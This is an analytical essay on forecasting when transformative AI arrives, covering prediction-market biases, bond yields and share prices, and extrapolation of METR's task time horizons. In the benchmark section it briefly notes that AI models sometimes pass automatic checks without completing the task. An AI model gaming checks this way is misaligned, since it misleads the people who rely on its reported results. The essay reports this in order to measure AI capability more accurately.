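Someone who buys a five-year contract can't use the money for anything else until the contract resolves, unless another trader buys it at a fair price. Suppose the exchange pays no interest on this money and traders want a return of 5% a year. A dollar in five years is then worth D = 1/1.05⁵, or about 78 cents, today. A trader who thinks the event has probability p will bet on it only at a price below

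D × p

and will bet against it only at a price above

1 − D × (1 − p)

The trader has no reason to trade at prices between those two. If the trader believes the probability is 10%, the limits are 0.78 × 10%, or about 8%, and 1 − 0.78 × 90%, or about 29%.

| Trader's belief | No reason to trade, without interest | No reason to trade, with 4% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% to 29% | 9% to 15% |
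| 50% | 39% to 61% | 47% to 53% |
| 90% | 71% to 92% | 85% to 91% |

If a market pays no interest on stakes, the range of prices at which a trader has no reason to bet is about 22 percentage points wide, whatever the trader believes. Nearly all of that range lies above the trader's estimate when the event is unlikely, and below it when the event is likely. If a few enthusiasts push the price of a 10% event up to 25%, everyone else can see that the price is wrong and still have no reason to correct it.

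The direction of the error therefore depends on the question. Prices can overstate the chance of an unlikely early arrival, which is early bias, and understate the chance of a likely arrival by some later deadline, which is late bias. The range for a 50% belief is symmetrical, so locked-up capital makes the market's median date less precise but not predictably too early or too late.

If the exchange pays 4% a year on each trader's stake, win or lose, the trader gives up only one percentage point a year and the ranges shrink to those in the last column. If it pays the full 5%, the ranges disappear. But people who follow AI may think they can earn much more elsewhere. A trader who expects 15% a year from AI shares and gives the event a 10% chance has no reason to trade at prices between about 6% and 50%, even with 4% interest.

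Running the same calculation backwards gives the range of beliefs consistent with a price. Kalshi's price of 73% for an announcement before 2031 had about four and a half years to run. If positions earned no interest and traders required a 5% annual return, anyone who put the probability between 66% and 91% would have had no reason to trade at that price. For the 64% price with two and a half years to run, the range is 59% to 72%.

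This may explain an odd pattern in those prices. Taken literally, they imply that if no company announces AGI before 2029, there is a 19% chance of an announcement during 2029. If 2029 also passes without one, the chance for 2030 is only 7%. Traders might believe that the announcement will come soon or not for a long time. Or they might believe that the chance by 2031 is well above 73% but not want to tie up money for the extra two years.

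The problem is extreme for much longer contracts. In April 2026, according to *kalshi scraper*, a dataset of Kalshi prices, a contract on Elon Musk visiting Mars before he dies or before August 2099 last traded at 11 cents. Betting against it cost 90 cents. If Musk lives another 30 years and never goes, that bet earns about 0.35% a year before any interest, so even someone certain he will stay on Earth has little reason to make it.

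Locked-up capital distorts the prices of short contracts much less. The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket, another large exchange, gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year. A trader who was certain that OpenAI wouldn't could have earned 12% to 18% in about a year by betting against it, so locked-up capital is a poor explanation for those prices.

Page and Clemen tested this idea on a large set of market transactions in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (2013). Prices were fairly well calibrated when a contract had little time left, meaning events priced at 30% happened about 30% of the time. When a contract had a long time left, likely events were priced too low and unlikely ones too high, as the calculation predicts. Only traders willing to accept a low return could have made money from these errors. None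 of this applies to Metaculus, where members stake no money, although they also have less reason to put effort into a question that may not resolve for decades.

### What the winnings are worth

A contract on transformative AI pays out in a world that AI has transformed. If everyone is rich by then, an extra dollar matters less to the winner than it does today, so people will pay less for the contract than its probability suggests. Let m be the value of a dollar if the event happens, relative to its value if it doesn't. Ignoring the cost of waiting, a trader who believes p is willing to pay at most

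p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

If traders believe the event has a 50% chance and a dollar will be worth half as much to them after it, the market price is 33%. This biases the forecast late, and the bias could be large.

The effect could also run the other way. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI would value a payout more if that happened, and might buy the contract as insurance at a price above the event's probability. Either way, the effect should be small for Kalshi's AGI contracts, because winners would probably collect soon after an announcement, while the economy was still much as it is now.

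If AI kills everyone, nobody can collect a payout, so m is zero in those worlds. For a trader who gives AGI a 50% chance and thinks a tenth of the worlds with AGI end before the contract pays, this lowers the acceptable price only from 50% to about 47%. Metaculus members put the chance of human extinction within five years of AGI at 1%, which would make the effect negligible. But their forecast has a similar problem, because nobody can earn a good score for correctly predicting extinction.

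### Thin trading, manipulation and self-selection

According to Fortune, people bet $5.7 billion on the 2026 football World Cup final through Kalshi and Polymarket. The Information reported that bets on which AI model would come next can also be large, with nearly $10 million on a single OpenAI release. Long-range questions can have very few traders. Manifold's play-money copy of the Metaculus question on general AI appears to have had 23, and Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* had seven, who put the probability of "yes" at 76%. With so few traders, one person's opinion can move the price a long way, which adds random error but not a consistent bias.

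A thin market is also cheap to manipulate. Sarma and colleagues warn that people with a stake in AI companies may want to distort prices to influence what others believe about timelines. Investors in those companies would mostly want early dates, although someone campaigning against AI regulation might prefer late ones. Other traders would normally profit by pushing the price back. They have less reason to do so when their capital would be locked up until the question resolves, so a manipulator who keeps the price at 25% for an event with a 10% chance may meet no opposition for years.

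Employees of AI companies could distort the announcement contracts more directly, since their employers decide when to make the announcement. Kalshi's rules bar anyone with important inside information from trading, and The Information reported that companies were hurrying to stop staff from betting on confidential information. Insider trading would usually make the price more accurate, though it is unfair to other traders.

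Early bias most likely comes from who takes part. 80,000 Hours thinks that Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI, as expected when people pick their own questions. In December 2024 they gave a 25% chance of general AI by 2027, while the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given a 25% chance of their version only by 2048. Self-selection probably does make Metaculus dates earlier than those of a random sample of good forecasters. It is less clear that it makes them too early, since the AI enthusiasts in Epoch AI's survey forecast the benchmarks of 2025 better than most people did.

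### Questions that have come due

Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus's community forecast has been well calibrated on resolved questions, most of which were short-term and well specified. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions like these, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to unusual ones. He also complains that the resolution criteria on prediction markets and Metaculus keep surprising users.

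Few questions about AGI itself have resolved. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it, and the question resolved no. Because this was a single question and an easy one, the result provides almost no evidence about bias.

The question on weakly general AI is more useful, although it is still open. In early 2020 its median was 2050. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* reported that the median later fell from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* records another median, of 18 October 2025. The last two dates have passed. If the current median of September 2027 is right, the 2020 forecast was more than 22 years too late, and the forecasts for those two dates were each a little under two years too early.

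Those early misses came largely from the criteria. To count as weakly general AI, a system has to pass a basic Turing test and a test of ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed a post by the business professor Ethan Mollick, who counted everything except the Atari game as done, though by three different models. The question requires one system to do it all, and at least one Manifold trader bet against weak AGI in 2025 for these reasons. Narrow criteria can therefore delay a resolution as well as bring it forward. AI companies have little commercial reason to make a general-purpose model practise an Atari game from 1984, so the question could stay open well after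 one of them could have built a system that meets the criteria.

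## Interest rates and share prices

The market in US government debt is vastly larger than any market in AGI contracts, and nobody has to write resolution criteria for it. In a January 2023 essay, *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, interest rates would already be high. (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect all public information.)

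### Why expecting transformative AI should raise interest rates

People have less reason to save if they expect to die soon, or to be much richer later, when an extra dollar will matter less to them. Fewer people then want to lend and more want to borrow, so interest rates rise. Transformative AI could make people rich or kill them, and expecting either should raise rates.

The argument concerns the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation. In its simplest form:

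r = ρ + δ + σg

Here r is the real rate, ρ is pure time preference (how much people prefer to consume now just because it is now), δ is the annual risk of extinction, g is expected annual growth in consumption, and σ is aversion to uneven consumption over time. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. They fold δ into ρ, but the two are easier to follow separately. With no extinction risk, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. An extinction risk of 1% a year would add one percentage point to each rate. The real rate depends heavily on σ, and economists dispute its value. If σ is 2 and there is no extinction risk, the two rates are 5% and 21%.

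The formula assumes that investors know what growth will be. Suppose instead they think there is an even chance that money will be worthless to them in ten years, because everyone will be either dead or very rich. Lenders then need twice as much back in the other half of cases, which requires an extra return of 7.2% a year. If the even chance is over thirty years, the extra return is only 2.3% a year, so distant dates affect rates much less than near ones.

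Some evidence supports both halves of the theory. In data from the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, Chow and colleagues found that higher yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth. They also cite research from Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their life expectancy. But none of the four countries in the bond data grew at close to 10% a year in the period, so the data can't show how rates behave when investors expect explosive growth.

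### What the rates of 2022 implied

At the end of 2022 the real rate on both 10-year and 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. To estimate what the rate should have been, Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. If it arrives, there is an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year and a 15% chance that humanity goes extinct.

| Chance of transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
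|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's 2022 update) | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

Real rates in their data had never exceeded 5%, so they concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years. Market prices did not seem to imply a particularly high probability of it even within 30 to 50 years.

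The alternative was that the market was badly wrong, in which case investors could make a fortune by betting against bonds. If rates rose by three percentage points, privately held US government debt would lose about 12% of its value, or $2 trillion, with roughly half of that loss on bonds maturing in more than ten years. Chow and colleagues doubted that skilled investors would pass up such a large profit.

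Interest rates depend on when investors expect consumption to change, so even a perfectly accurate bond market would indicate when AI transforms the economy, not when AI becomes capable of it. An investor who expects AGI in 2030 but no effect on growth until 2040 has no reason to demand a high return on a ten-year bond.

### Real yields in 2026

The US government sells inflation-protected bonds, known as TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their yield is therefore a fairly direct measure of the real interest rate. According to State Street, an asset manager, the 10-year yield rose from about −1.1% in mid-2021 to about 1.9% in April 2026. Eastmoney's *美国10年期TIPS中标收益率创2008年以来新高* (2026) reported that the government sold 10-year TIPS in July at a yield of 2.438%, the highest at auction since 2008.

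The yield on 30-year US Treasury bonds without inflation protection passed 5.61% on 29 September, a level last seen in 2002 (The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026)). If investors expected inflation of 2.5%, the real rate would be about 3.1%.

The change in these yields since 2022 is a better guide to expectations about AI than their level. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, a real rate of 2.44% implies expected growth of only 1.4% a year, which is nothing unusual. But the model was already giving rates that were too high in 2022, when it put the rate without any AI at 2.8%. The 10-year real rate rose by about 0.8 points between the end of 2022 and July 2026. If AI caused all of that rise, the model implies a chance of transformative AI of about 1.1% a year, or 11% by mid-2036. A ten-year bond carries no information about later years, but if the yearly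 chance stayed the same, the median date would be in the late 2080s. An even chance by 2036 would have added about five points to the rate.

AI probably did not cause all of the rise in yields. In *Is It Real?*, Chinn (2026) found that the rise in 10-year yields between February and September 2026 was mostly a rise in real rates, so inflation expectations cannot explain much of it. But strong economic data can raise real rates too, and in *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher*, Phillips (2026) linked September's sell-off to both a strong economic report and fear of inflation. The model gives a later date if AI's share of the rise is smaller.

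### What else moves real rates

A date inferred this way is wrong if something other than expectations of AI is moving interest rates, or if those expectations do not affect rates as the formula assumes.

| Influence | Effect on real rates | Error in the inferred date |
|---|---|---|
| Investors who have not considered transformative AI | Lower | Late |
| Demand for safe assets | Lower | Late |
| Precautionary saving | Lower | Late |
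| Gains that go to a few owners | Usually lower | Late |
| Government deficits | Higher | Early |
| Borrowing to build data centers | Higher | Early |

One commenter on the 2023 essay thought traders had not estimated the probability of transformative AI, in which case prices could not reflect an estimate. Another noted that traders at Jane Street, a large trading firm, don't make multi-year bets on interest rates with the firm's money, so a trader there who wanted to bet on transformative AI would have to raise the money elsewhere. Anyone who bets against bonds may also have to wait years for other investors to agree, and needs the profit to arrive while money is still useful.

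The commenters debated what Covid shows about how quickly markets react. American share prices began to crash on 20 February 2020, two weeks after one commenter's household had started stocking up. Another commenter pointed out that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each confirmed ten or more new cases, which makes the market's reaction look faster. Either way, the delay was a matter of weeks, and missing transformative AI for years would be a much bigger failure. Bond investors are now thinking about AI. PIMCO, a large bond manager, has argued that AI may lower interest rates in the medium term even if it raises growth, partly because people will save more as a precaution. So inattention was probably a larger source of late bias in 2022 than it is today.

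Precautionary saving can keep a very large expected change from showing in interest rates. Suppose an investor thinks she is equally likely to see her consumption grow by 10% a year for a decade because of AI or to lose her job to it, so that her consumption shrinks by 3% a year. A dollar would be worth far more to her in the bad case, so she saves for it. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, she would accept a real rate of 2.4%, and so would an investor who is certain of 1.4% growth. The July 2026 yield is therefore equally consistent with either investor's expectations.

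Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, found a similar effect for the whole economy. They estimated from companies' AI spending and the value of the stock market that investors should expect long-run growth of about 7% a year. Under the simple formula, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 7% would raise the real rate by five percentage points. In their model, the rate rises by only about half a percentage point because the growth is uncertain.

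Chow and colleagues considered the possibility that only a few people would gain from AI. They argued that investors influence interest rates in proportion to their wealth, so if the rich expected to become much richer, their reluctance to save would still push rates up. The economist Caleb Maresca has since built a model in which rates don't rise, because the people whose saving sets the safe interest rate are not the ones who gain from AI. According to his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. With growth at 11%, the simple formula would give an interest rate of 12%.

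But unequal gains can also raise interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presents an earlier model in which each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. In the model, competition for those shares raises rates substantially before the arrival.

The early biases are easier to see in the current data. MetLife, an insurer and asset manager, points out that companies are raising money for AI on top of government deficits that have grown since Covid, and this combined demand for money pushes real rates up. Wachter and Wachter put capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $155 billion in 2022 and forecast it at $755 billion in 2026, or 2.4% of American GDP. This spending is partly a real signal, since companies would not spend so much unless they expected AI to be profitable.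 But it would raise rates even if everyone involved expected AI to be only as important as cloud computing.

### Bond yields around model releases

The level of interest rates is hard to interpret because so many things affect it. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi looked instead at how US government bond yields changed around AI news. They took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and tracked yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after. For comparison, they ran the same calculation 5,000 times on random dates from the same years.

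If AI progress raises expected growth or the risk of extinction, news of faster progress should raise yields. Instead, yields fell after releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi split the releases by whether the Metaculus median forecast for general AI had moved earlier or later around that date. The declines were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected AI sooner, and yields changed little around the other 13.

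The result is fairly solid for such a small sample. After correcting for the number of different bonds tested, a pattern as strong as the one around the 17 "faster" releases would arise by chance less than 1% of the time using 15 trading days on each side of a release, and 4% of the time using 30. For all releases together, the chances are 4% and 13%. Leaving out any one release makes little difference, but leaving out some combinations of two or three can make the result statistically insignificant.

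Its meaning is much less clear. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 points. Thirty such releases would lower expected growth by about 1.5 points and, with the aversion of 2 they assume, real rates by nearly three points. Yet the 10-year real yield was slightly higher in April 2026 than at the end of 2022. Other forces would have had to raise it by more than three points, which is possible but seems unlikely.

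Andrews and Farboodi discuss several explanations in which investors do expect faster growth:

- As in Maresca's 2026 model, the gains may go to people who own risky assets, while those who hold safe bonds expect to consume less.
- AI may enrich households that save most of what they gain, and some of that saving goes into bonds.
- Faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The cost of insuring against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which counts somewhat against this.

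They cannot tell which is right. They also report a puzzle from Daniel Björkegren, who found that yields rise around releases of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to use.

The study is good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but it also weakens attempts to infer an arrival date from the level of rates. If news of faster AI progress lowers yields, a low yield is no longer evidence that investors expect AI to arrive late.

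### Share prices

Chow and colleagues thought it was futile to look for the date of transformative AI in share prices, even though enthusiasm for AI is much easier to see there than in interest rates. A share's price is roughly P = D/r, where D is annual profit and r is the interest rate used to discount future profits. Transformative AI could raise both D and r. If a company's profits double but r rises from 5% to 11%, its shares lose 9% of their value. Chow and colleagues also note that shares become worthless if AI kills everyone, that a government might seize the profits of whoever builds transformative AI, and that the builder might not be publicly traded. This last problem shrinks as AI companies go public.

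A commenter replied that the price of semiconductor shares relative to other shares avoids much of this, since chipmakers should gain more than most companies from an AI boom. That makes it a reasonable measure of expected demand for chips, but it does not distinguish a boom that transforms society from one that only puts many more chips in data centers. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response to model releases in either the S&P 500 index or the shares of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

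Very high valuations can also rest on ordinary profits. Suppose investors value an AI company at $2 trillion, want a return of 10% a year, and expect it to be worth 25 times its annual profit in five years. By then it would have to be worth $3.2 trillion and earn about $130 billion a year. That is a huge profit for one company, but only about 0.4% of American GDP, so investors can expect it without expecting an industrial revolution. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) point out in *Pricing Transformative AI*, the first version of their study, that AI companies could earn large profits by replacing workers at slightly lower cost, which would add little to growth.

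Investors might pay more for technology shares than they think the profits justify. Chen (2026), an economist at the US Federal Reserve, suggests that people buy them partly as insurance, because the shares would probably do well if AI took their owners' jobs. In that case, a high price reflects how much people fear transformative AI as well as how likely they think it is.

Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the inputs with real predictive value, because investors stand to lose money. Wachter and Wachter use stock market valuations to estimate about a 4% chance each year after 2030 of a further boom, meaning another 2.7-fold jump in the AI sector's productivity. Their estimate is more specific than most readings of share prices, which give no yearly probability. But a jump in one sector's productivity is a much smaller change than transformative AI, and the estimate depends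 on their model of how such jumps affect the economy.

### Whether the direction of the bias can be known

In 2022, a literal reading of interest rates probably gave too late a date for transformative AI. Few bond investors seem to have been thinking about transformative AI, and even if they had been, precautionary saving would have hidden much of the effect on rates. By 2026 investors were paying more attention, while deficits and spending on data centers were pushing rates up. Nobody has measured these influences well enough to say which is larger.

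A worse problem is that economists no longer agree on whether expecting AI raises or lowers interest rates. The same yield could point to an early arrival or a late one, so adding or subtracting years can't correct the forecast. This means the bond market can't serve as either the early-biased or the late-biased method in a triangulation. Bond yields do make it unlikely that investors as a group are nearly certain of explosive and widely shared growth within a decade.

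The method has no useful track record to settle the matter either. Based on Chow and colleagues' historical data, the 1.6% rate at the end of 2022 predicted average US growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade, which can't be checked until the end of 2032. They suggested creating bonds or contracts that pay out according to GDP growth many years ahead. Their prices would be much easier to interpret than Treasury yields, although a payout would still be worth less to people AI had already made rich.

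## Extrapolating benchmarks and task length

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems, measures AI directly, whereas bond yields reflect deficits, saving and fear as well as expectations of AI. To turn benchmark results into a date, a forecaster chooses a measure, fits a curve to its past values and picks a threshold that stands for the target event. Forecasters can soon check the curve against new results, but they cannot check the threshold until the event happens.

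Most benchmarks are poorly suited to extrapolation. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that they stop registering further progress. It is also hard to say what an AI that scores 80% on a test could do at work. METR tried to solve both problems with the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. This measure has no maximum and is expressed in hours of human work.

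### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to greatly speed up a program that tests trading strategies. A computer can score every task.

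They then timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each task. For 21 tasks they estimated the length themselves. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and for each model they fitted this curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 80% on the same curve.

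The last step was to plot the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fit a straight line. The 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1, which has 228 tasks. The new tasks changed the estimated growth rate, even though the models were mostly the same:

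| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not rerun the models from before 2023, so the first row combines old and new measurements. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the results for some recent models as they stood in October 2026:

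| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |

On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with an 80% horizon of just over three hours. It also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

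A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, though people often misread it as the time the AI spends working. AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, but people often take it as the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

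### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon is h today and doubles every T days, it reaches a threshold H after

T × log₂(H/h) days

Kwa and colleagues chose a threshold of one month of work, or 167 hours. They thought an AI that could do month-long tasks might be able to write large applications, and a month is also about how long a new employee takes to become useful. Their central date for AI reaching this threshold was mid-2029, or 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and early 2025 continued.

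The table repeats the calculation starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026. It uses the same working week and year as a similar projection in *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026).

| Doubling time | One week (40 hours) | One month (167 hours) | One year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | July 2026 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | September 2026 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
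| 196 days | January 2027 | February 2028 | January 2030 |

The dates run from mid-2026 to early 2030, although every row uses a doubling time that METR published. The longer doubling time delays the one-week date by six months and the one-year date by more than two years, because the one-year threshold is further away.

Raising the threshold from a month to a year adds about 3.6 doublings. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds nearly as many, because Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is a tenth as long as its 50% horizon. With a doubling time of 131 days, the stricter reliability requirement alone moves the one-month date from June 2027 to about the end of August 2028. The starting point is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 covers 3.5 doublings, or about 15 months of progress.

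Thresholds also change, often for less formal reasons than doubling times do. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by six months. (The horizon is only one input to the group's model.)

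### Why extrapolations of the trend have been late

On the version 1.1 tasks, o3 has a horizon of about two hours. A forecaster in April 2025 who extrapolated from that horizon using the long-run doubling time of 207 days would have predicted a 12-hour horizon around the end of September 2026. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, almost eight months earlier.

That error is less certain than it looks, because the same forecast's figure for February, 5.4 hours, is just inside the interval for Opus 4.6. But only three months later, the Mythos preview had an 80% horizon more than two and a half times as long as Opus 4.6's. At the long-run rate, that increase would have taken more than nine months.

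The most common cause of such errors is averaging a recent fast trend with an older slow one. Cotra (2026) describes doing this in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 she forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she suspected that growth had sped up and raised her median to 24 hours. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours would have given about 41 hours using the doubling time since 2023, and more than 110 using the doubling time since 2024. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too low.

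Forecasters have a reason to hedge in this way, since the recent trend always rests on fewer models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven models for 2024 and early 2025, and put little confidence in that trend. Forecasters can also err by expecting a sudden speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen fairly good arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of little more than two hours. He estimated that progress in 2025 had been about 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

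The shortage of long tasks is a second problem. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them. Within a month of releasing this version, METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated. The shortage mostly adds random error, because whether a model's measured horizon is 10 hours or 40 then depends on a handful of tasks. But it can also bias the fitted trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* leaves out models whose horizon exceeds 16 hours, a rule taken from METR. The rule is sensible because those measurements are unreliable, but it removes the highest points from the end of the trend line. If growth is speeding up, the remaining points will make it look slower than it is.

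Saturation also makes results depend more on how the analyst handles the data. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is only a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at the recent pace.

Other errors in the horizons have similarly small effects on the date. Kwa and colleagues ignored failed human attempts, although nearly half of the attempts at their longer tasks failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks then count as harder. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis could not test, with public data, whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, their times would make those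 tasks look too short, and the measured growth would be too slow.

Ordinary percentage scores are another source of late bias. They usually follow an S-shaped curve, flat near zero, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 2% to 5% in six months. A straight line adds three points every six months and reaches 75% after almost 12 years. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, on which the odds of a correct answer grow by a constant factor, reaches 75% in about two years. Near the top, the bias is early instead, because a straight line drawn through the steep part predicts the last few points too soon.

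Finally, published time horizons always lag behind the best AI. METR publishes a horizon only after a model is public. By early October, it had skipped several important releases, including GPT-5.5, and had not updated its page since May. A reader who treats the highest published horizon as the current limit of AI starts the extrapolation too low.

### Why a threshold can come before the event

Even an accurate forecast of the time horizon would give too early a date for transformative AI if AI does much better on METR's tasks than on the real work those tasks are meant to represent. There are several reasons to think it does.

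A computer had to be able to score every task in the original set. Developers can use the same kind of automatic check to train a model by reinforcement learning, so AI probably improves fastest on the tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark. AI can sometimes pass a check without completing the task. METR's staff look for such runs and rescore them, but most benchmark results aren't reviewed this way.

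METR has tested how much automatic scoring overstates AI performance. It reports on its time horizons page that performance dropped substantially when people judged an AI's work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR did not derive a trend from this result, so it doesn't show whether the gap is closing.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a METR update with much longer and more open-ended tasks that need more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The score of zero on designing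 evaluations is evidence that AI could not yet do this part of AI research, but it is very weak evidence of when AI will, because scores at the bottom of an S-shaped curve are near zero whether the rise is one year away or ten.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. They come with complete instructions, don't involve dealing with other people, and require no prior knowledge of the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried some real tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. So an AI with a 12-hour horizon can do what an experienced employee does in about 40 minutes to two and a half hours. This matters for the Automated Coder, which has to replace a company's own engineers.

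A benchmark is contaminated when its problems or their solutions appear in a model's training data. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of contamination in widely used benchmarks. Contamination makes scores too high, and if newer models have seen more of the answers, it also makes the trend too steep. METR reduces the risk by keeping some of its tasks private. SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, takes its problems from public code. Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of about 70 days on it, compared with 143 days on their own tasks over a similar period. They thought the main cause was that the benchmark's human completion times were too short for the easiest problems, but contamination could have contributed.

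### Best performance and reliable performance

Many jobs need an AI that is right nearly every time, and a 50% horizon can grow a lot without much progress towards that reliability. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled from 5.9 hours to 12, while the 80% horizon rose only from 66 minutes to 70. These estimates are noisy, but a forecaster who looked only at the 50% horizon would have missed that reliable performance had hardly changed.

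Nobody knows how short the horizons are at still higher reliability. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) draws attention to the gap between 50% and 80% horizons. If an AI had the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, as a half-life suggests, its 99% horizon would be about 1/70 of its 50% horizon, or ten minutes for Opus 4.6. Extending METR's own curve to 99% gives about 19 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, so a forecaster whose target event requires 99% reliability has no measured starting point.

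### How much later the date should be

If horizons on real work are shorter by some constant factor but double equally fast, the correction is simple. A factor of k delays the date by log₂ k doublings. With a doubling time of 131 days:

| Reason the horizon is shorter | Factor | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The event requires 80% reliability, not 50% (Opus 4.6) | 10 | 14 months |
| The AI replaces people who know the project | 5 to 18 | 10 to 18 months |
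| Work inside OpenAI and Google differs from METR's tasks | 33 to 41 | 22 to 23 months |
| The event depends on a field where AI is much weaker | 1,000 | 43 months |

The first row does not apply to a forecast that already uses 80% horizons, and the second and third overlap, so adding up the column would exaggerate the delay. The factor of 1,000 is illustrative. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

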